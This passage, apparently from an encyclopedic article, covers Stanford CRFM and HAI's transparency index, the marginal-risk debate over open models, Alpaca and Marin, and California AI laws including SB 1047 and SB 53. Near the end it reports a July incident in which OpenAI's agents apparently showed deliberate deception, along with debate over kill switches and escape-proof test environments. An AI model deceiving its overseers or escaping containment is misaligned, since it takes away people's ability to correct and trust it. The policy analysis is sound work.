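| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the 17-point fall came from scoring a different set of companies. Four newcomers averaged about 22 points, and several companies from 2024 dropped out. Among the seven companies that took part in the same way both times, the average hardly changed, although the test had become harder. Individual scores in that group changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points, Meta losing 29 and OpenAI losing 14.

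Some companies became more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had used. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to report, down from 74% the year before. The evidence suggests a retreat by several important companies more than an industry-wide collapse in transparency.

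CRFM had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. The 2026 journal paper by Wan and colleagues is the 2025 edition.

### What a score means

A company can score high by disclosing a lot even if its model isn't open, meaning that the public can't download it. Writer keeps its model closed and scored 72, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download theirs and scored 31, 32 and 26. Researchers can examine and modify a model they download, but they can't learn from it what the data workers earned or how many people use the model. In all three editions, though, developers of open-weight models disclosed more on average than the others.

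A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM earned a point for reporting its model's results on a test of harmful behavior, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point if both results had been 0.30. Unpublished tests earn no credit, as in the AI Index's comparison of safety reporting.

The total also depends on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects real differences in attitude, because the first group also did better on six indicators that outsiders can easily check, such as whether the company publishes its terms of use. But the gap on those indicators was much smaller, at 4.6 points to 3.5.

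A more basic objection is that a company can behave badly, admit it and score well. Under the rules in Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company earned the point for disclosing data workers' wages even if it reported paying them nothing. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that the researchers chose not to rate responsibility, because regulators and the public need the facts before they can demand better conduct.

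That answer is sound as long as someone acts on the facts. Otherwise, a good score can serve as easy publicity, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* warns that companies may use transparency to fend off stricter rules. Companies have rarely admitted bad conduct and more often refuse to answer. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 indicators in 2025, and Google declined to disclose it on 30. The more common danger is that readers mistake a disclosure score for a rating of a company's ethics.

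The researchers declare interests of their own. HAI's Hoffman-Yee program helped fund the first edition, and Liang co-founded Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers. Kevin Klyman, who led the project with Rishi Bommasani, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say the scores were final by then and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Disclosure can't replace independent testing, but outsiders who probe a model for flaws may lose their accounts or face legal action. In 2024, CRFM researchers and others called on AI companies to promise legal protection to those who test in good faith.

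### From scores to laws

Wan and colleagues say that the EU AI Act's transparency rules and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a US bill that died in committee, both incorporated the first FMTI. The timing makes this plausible, since the FMTI appeared in October 2023, while EU negotiators were still working on the final text, and two House Democrats introduced the bill that December.

But the European Parliament had already asked for some of the same disclosures before the FMTI came out, as Stanford HAI acknowledged at the time, so overlap between the indicators and the law doesn't prove that the index influenced the law. The final Act also requires little public disclosure apart from a summary of training data. Most of the information goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the models.

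By 2025 the law was also influencing the FMTI, whose team matched its data indicators to the EU's template for that summary. Bommasani helped write the EU's code of practice for these models while leading the FMTI, and CRFM researchers helped write California's report on frontier AI. The researchers' expertise probably reached lawmakers through this work as well as through the scores.

The effect on companies is better documented, because their reports contain previously unpublished facts. For example, an earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft, despite promising the White House to secure them. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time.

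### Should anyone be able to download a model?

CRFM's best-known contribution to the debate over open-weight models is the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it. The argument for open release that builds on this idea has four premises:

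1. A restriction on release can prevent only the harm that the release would add. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same instructions, withholding the model prevents little.
2. Existing defenses stop some of the added harm. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.
3. Open models have benefits that a restriction would sacrifice, including independent research, competition and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own computers.
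4. For many feared uses, nobody has shown that open models add much harm. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, often failed to compare a model with ordinary internet access.

Governments should therefore restrict open models only where the added harm is likely to exceed the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open image models had added to harm by making it easier to produce sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

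The fourth premise is the weakest, because a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. This weakness matters more for open models, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add a filter or shut the model down. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards, and later advances may make the old weights more dangerous. For example, someone could connect them to better software tools or train them further on a stronger model's output.

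Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose that each of five releases raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by two percentage points over the best tool already available. Each release looks acceptable by itself, but together they add ten points, and nobody can withdraw any of them. Assessors can detect this cumulative increase by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

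The pace of open models makes this more urgent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in the length of tasks they can handle. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders may have only that long to prepare before open models catch up. Marginal risk is still the right quantity to estimate, but developers of the most capable models need to estimate it before release, while they can still decide against releasing them.

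### Alpaca and Marin

In March 2023, CRFM researchers released Alpaca. They trained the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Generating the data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca performed about as well as the OpenAI model.

Alpaca also gave false answers, such as that the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. Within about a week Stanford took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. The training data and code stayed online, so anyone with access to LLaMA could rebuild the model.

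Alpaca's marginal risk was probably low, since OpenAI already sold access to a model of similar ability. But OpenAI could suspend a customer who abused its model, and nobody could cut off someone running a copy of Alpaca at home. Removing the demo didn't change this. The recipe also became more powerful without further work by Stanford, because people could apply it to each new, better open-weight model.

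CRFM's later project, Marin, publishes its data, code and training records as well as its model weights. Researchers propose experiments in public before running them, so outsiders can also see the ones that fail. Its first main model, released in May 2025 with 8 billion parameters, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests. A version with 32 billion parameters followed later that year.

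Few developers go this far. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI.

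## Advice to governments and the dispute over California's AI safety bill

HAI's best-known program for lawmakers is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, three days of classes at Stanford for congressional aides who draft bills and brief members. LegiStorm (2024) counted 24 staffers at the first boot camp in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. At the 2025 boot camp, 25 staffers met 43 faculty and scholars. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the August 2026 session, lists 24 staffers, of whom 11 worked for Democrats, 10 for Republicans and 3 for committees.

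Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), filed with the U.S. House of Representatives, lists Stanford as the "sole sponsor" of the 2025 trip and reports spending of about $1,700 on one House committee aide's travel, hotel and meals. According to Best of AI, most of the money in 2023 came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Russell Wald said HAI's policy division took no corporate funding.

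Companies still feature prominently on the program. In 2025 the speakers included the heads of AI policy at Google and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at the main dinner. In 2026 four of the six evening speakers held senior posts at technology companies. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, Fei-Fei Li ran World Labs, John Hennessy chaired Alphabet's board and Condoleezza Rice sat on the board of C3.ai. Academics taught most of the daytime classes, and the session on governance included Deborah Raji, known for exposing flaws in commercial facial recognition.

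HAI also has an interest in some of its advice. In the 2026 welcome note she co-signed, Li told staffers that lasting leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem." The audience included the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Stanford would receive some of that money, though the advice may well be right.

In 2024–25, HAI published nine policy briefs, on subjects such as fairness in Medicare payments, and answered four federal requests for comment, according to the institute. It trained 44 California state staffers on campus and 1,234 officials from 80 countries online. It placed eight students in Washington, one of whom drafted bills for Senator Todd Young.

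HAI's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) checks whether governments do what they have promised. In 2022 its researchers examined two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They found public proof of implementation for fewer than 40% of the requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so the true share may be higher. HAI later tracked President Biden's 2023 order on AI in the same way.

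### Public computing for researchers

HAI's longest campaign is for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics publicly funded computing power and data. Li and John Etchemendy began advocating it in 2019, at first calling it the "National Research Cloud." Congress authorized a task force in 2020, and Li served on it. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, with contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft.

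*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) argues that if only companies can afford to build advanced models, students have to join a company to learn how, and the public loses a source of independent expertise. Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer model in 2017 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023. In the week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

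Klyman and colleagues also compare $340 billion of industry investment in 2021 with $1.5 billion of US government funding for academic AI research. This exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is global and the second covers only US grants to universities. The gap in chips is large enough to support their argument on its own.

The main objection to the plan is that it would subsidize the companies it is meant to counterbalance. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of the industry, warned that a national resource would probably rent its computing from the big cloud providers and so deepen researchers' dependence on them. An HAI white paper that year, which Wald co-wrote, found that renting could cost several times as much as a public machine in steady use. It recommended paying for cloud access at first while testing publicly owned computers.

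The objection has some force because the pilot relies on company contributions. Public ownership would answer most of it. Klyman and colleagues point to Switzerland's national supercomputing center, which offers academics more than 10,000 H100s, although a public center still has to buy its chips from a supplier.

The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a permanent basis in law. It failed to pass in the 2023–24 Congress, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supported NAIRR that July, and the National Science Foundation then offered up to $35 million for a center to run it, far less than the task force's $2.6 billion.

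### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. The harms included mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

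The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to have a written safety plan and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model. The developer would also have had to test the model before release, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a company whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

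The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, which Bengio (2024) called "a positive and reasonable step." Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed," according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he called it too broad and wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings. He also objected that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

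### Li's case against the bill

The bill's opponents in Congress relied partly on Li. In August 2024, Li made four arguments against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024). The legislature softened the bill later that month, so her arguments are harder to sustain against the final text than against the version she criticized.

Li first argued that the bill would make developers liable when other people misused their models, although nobody can predict every use. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required no such prediction. It asked only for reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms. The final text also moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model. Li was right that a company could have had to pay after someone else's crime, but only if the company had broken its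 own duties under the bill. The bill posed little risk to the "budding coders" mentioned in Li's article.

The argument about open models was that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from software that someone might delete. This was a misreading of the bill, whose shutdown duty applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control. Meta, for example, would not have had to disable a model on a student's laptop.

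The argument is stronger when it rests on the duty of care. A developer that couldn't stop users from removing an open-weight model's safeguards might have decided not to release its most powerful models. But the bill excluded harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere, which is close to CRFM's idea of marginal risk. Whether the bill would have blocked valuable releases depends on how courts would have interpreted "reasonable care."

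Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She conceded that universities were far below the bill's $100 million threshold, but they might cross it if public investment grew. At $2 per chip-hour, Princeton's 300 chips would take about 19 years to use $100 million of computing, while a public center with 10,000 chips could do it in seven months. Li's worry was therefore reasonable if HAI's campaign for public computing succeeded, but it was about a possible future and could have justified an exemption for universities. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which Li's article did not mention.

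The last argument was that the bill set an arbitrary threshold and ignored present harms such as bias and deepfakes. The bill did ignore those harms, but that is a weak objection because a legislature can deal with different harms in different laws. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

Later events gave more support to the complaint about the threshold. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. A cost threshold can miss a capable model from an efficient developer. This is a reason to add other tests for which models a law should cover, but it doesn't show that the most expensive models need no rules.

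Senator Scott Wiener's office defended the bill in August 2024 as a "light touch" measure because it wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. At a town hall, Wiener said it covered only the "absolute largest models," according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Li ended her article by offering to work with him on a different law.

### The World Labs question

Li was also running World Labs, a startup worth a billion dollars. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, whose partners opposed the bill. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely objected that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's article had mentioned the company. The author's note beside the article did leave it out, and introduced Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI."

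Fortune should have told its readers about Li's company, World Labs, and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, because Pelosi and others presented Li as an independent academic authority. World Labs probably had little direct interest in the bill, since it had raised $230 million by the time of the veto and a single training run above the bill's threshold would have cost almost half of that. Andreessen Horowitz had a wider interest because it invested in many AI companies. This doesn't show that Li wrote the article for an investor's benefit, and Marcus, who disputed most of its claims, was sure that Li had made them in good faith. The article's errors about the shutdown duty matter more to the argument, and anyone could check them against the bill.

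### Evidence-based policy

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of advanced models and their risks, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. CRFM's Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

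The report's central idea is that AI policy should be evidence-based and should also make companies produce more evidence. Evidence here includes experiments, forecasts and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. Tobacco companies, for example, knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. When a company controls the research, a lack of public evidence may only mean that it has kept its findings private.

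Bommasani, Li, Percy Liang and others developed the idea in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, that September. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares SB 53 with the vetoed bill and the report.

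| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California report | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety plan | Disclose safety, security, testing, data sources and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework; all covered developers publish a report with each new model |
| Outside testing | Annual independent audit | Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers say how far outsiders took part; no audit or legal protection |
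| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Consider protecting contractors and reports of dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks; large developers need an anonymous channel |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A government reporting system, starting with a narrow set of harms | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
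| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | No such duty proposed | Not required |

SB 53 follows the report most closely in its rules on publication and incident reporting. Its largest omission is outside testing, because without it a company can publish a detailed framework and still be the only one to check whether it works. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose the sources of their training data, although a separate California law requires them to publish a summary. Violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each, a small amount for a developer with revenue in the billions.

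Critics of evidence-based policy fear that it favors inaction. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a high standard of proof can delay regulation for years, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. An analysis by the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early rules might prove useless, but that waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if AI suddenly became more capable.

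Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can act now by requiring the evidence they lack. This works well for harms that build up gradually or come with some warning. If chatbots give a few users dangerous medical advice, incident reports can reveal the pattern before many more people are hurt. It works less well for a sudden disaster, because the first convincing report might come too late.

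Evidence also has no effect unless someone is required to act on it. Under SB 53, a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, publishes its decision and must then keep to it. Lawmakers could require action by deciding in advance which test results would delay a release. The California report comes close to accepting the critics' concern, conceding that if the forecasts of extreme risk are right, inaction now would have extremely serious consequences.

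### HAI's views on extreme risk

HAI describes itself as "representing a range of voices," which is accurate on extreme risk. It has no institutional position on whether AI could escape human control or kill large numbers of people. The institute itself does campaign for public computing, and its website has carried an article headed "We Must Pass the CREATE AI Act."

Li has been the most prominent skeptic. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Li called for policy based on "science, not science fiction," meaning what AI can do today rather than visions of utopia or apocalypse. In August 2026, *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived another of Li's sayings, which places responsibility on the people who build and use AI. The boot camp's welcome note that month, under Li's name, urged policymakers to act quickly "yet thoughtfully"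 and stressed research funding and American leadership.

Other HAI scholars sounded more alarmed a month later. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes a panel that HAI held in response to a July incident involving OpenAI's agents. The physicist Surya Ganguli said that groups of interacting models could develop properties that no single model has, and that the science of such groups had barely begun. The computer scientist Diyi Yang said the incident showed how little researchers understand about the incentives behind agents' collective behavior. Rob Reich, a political scientist and an associate director of HAI, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because no mature science can explain how the leading models behave.

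That concern is hard to fit into Li's picture of AI as a tool with human values. People choose how to train an agent and are responsible for the result, but the agent may still learn behavior that none of them wanted. The two views are closer on what to do, as Li's California report and the September panel both called for greater transparency and independent testing.

Pinney (2026) reported in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group* that Newsom put Reich on a four-person advisory board the same month. The other members are Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Reich previously advised the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The board will help carry out an executive order that calls for independent oversight of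 AI companies, safety checks and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included both outside audits and a shutdown duty. The new plan differs mainly in its legal force. SB 1047 would have required companies to build the shutdown capability before training and let the attorney general sue them. An executive order directs state agencies, so California would probably need a new law to impose the same duty on private developers. The order also treats as an open technical question "whether a model can be reliably shut down," as Goldman put it, while SB 1047 assumed that developers could find a way.

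Li's objection about open models would apply to the new plan only if California tried to regulate copies outside the developer's control. Since nobody can recall those copies, the state would have to set conditions before release. Reich told Pinney that a test environment no agent could escape would be a "band-aid" and that governments would gain more from better ways of testing what the models can do.
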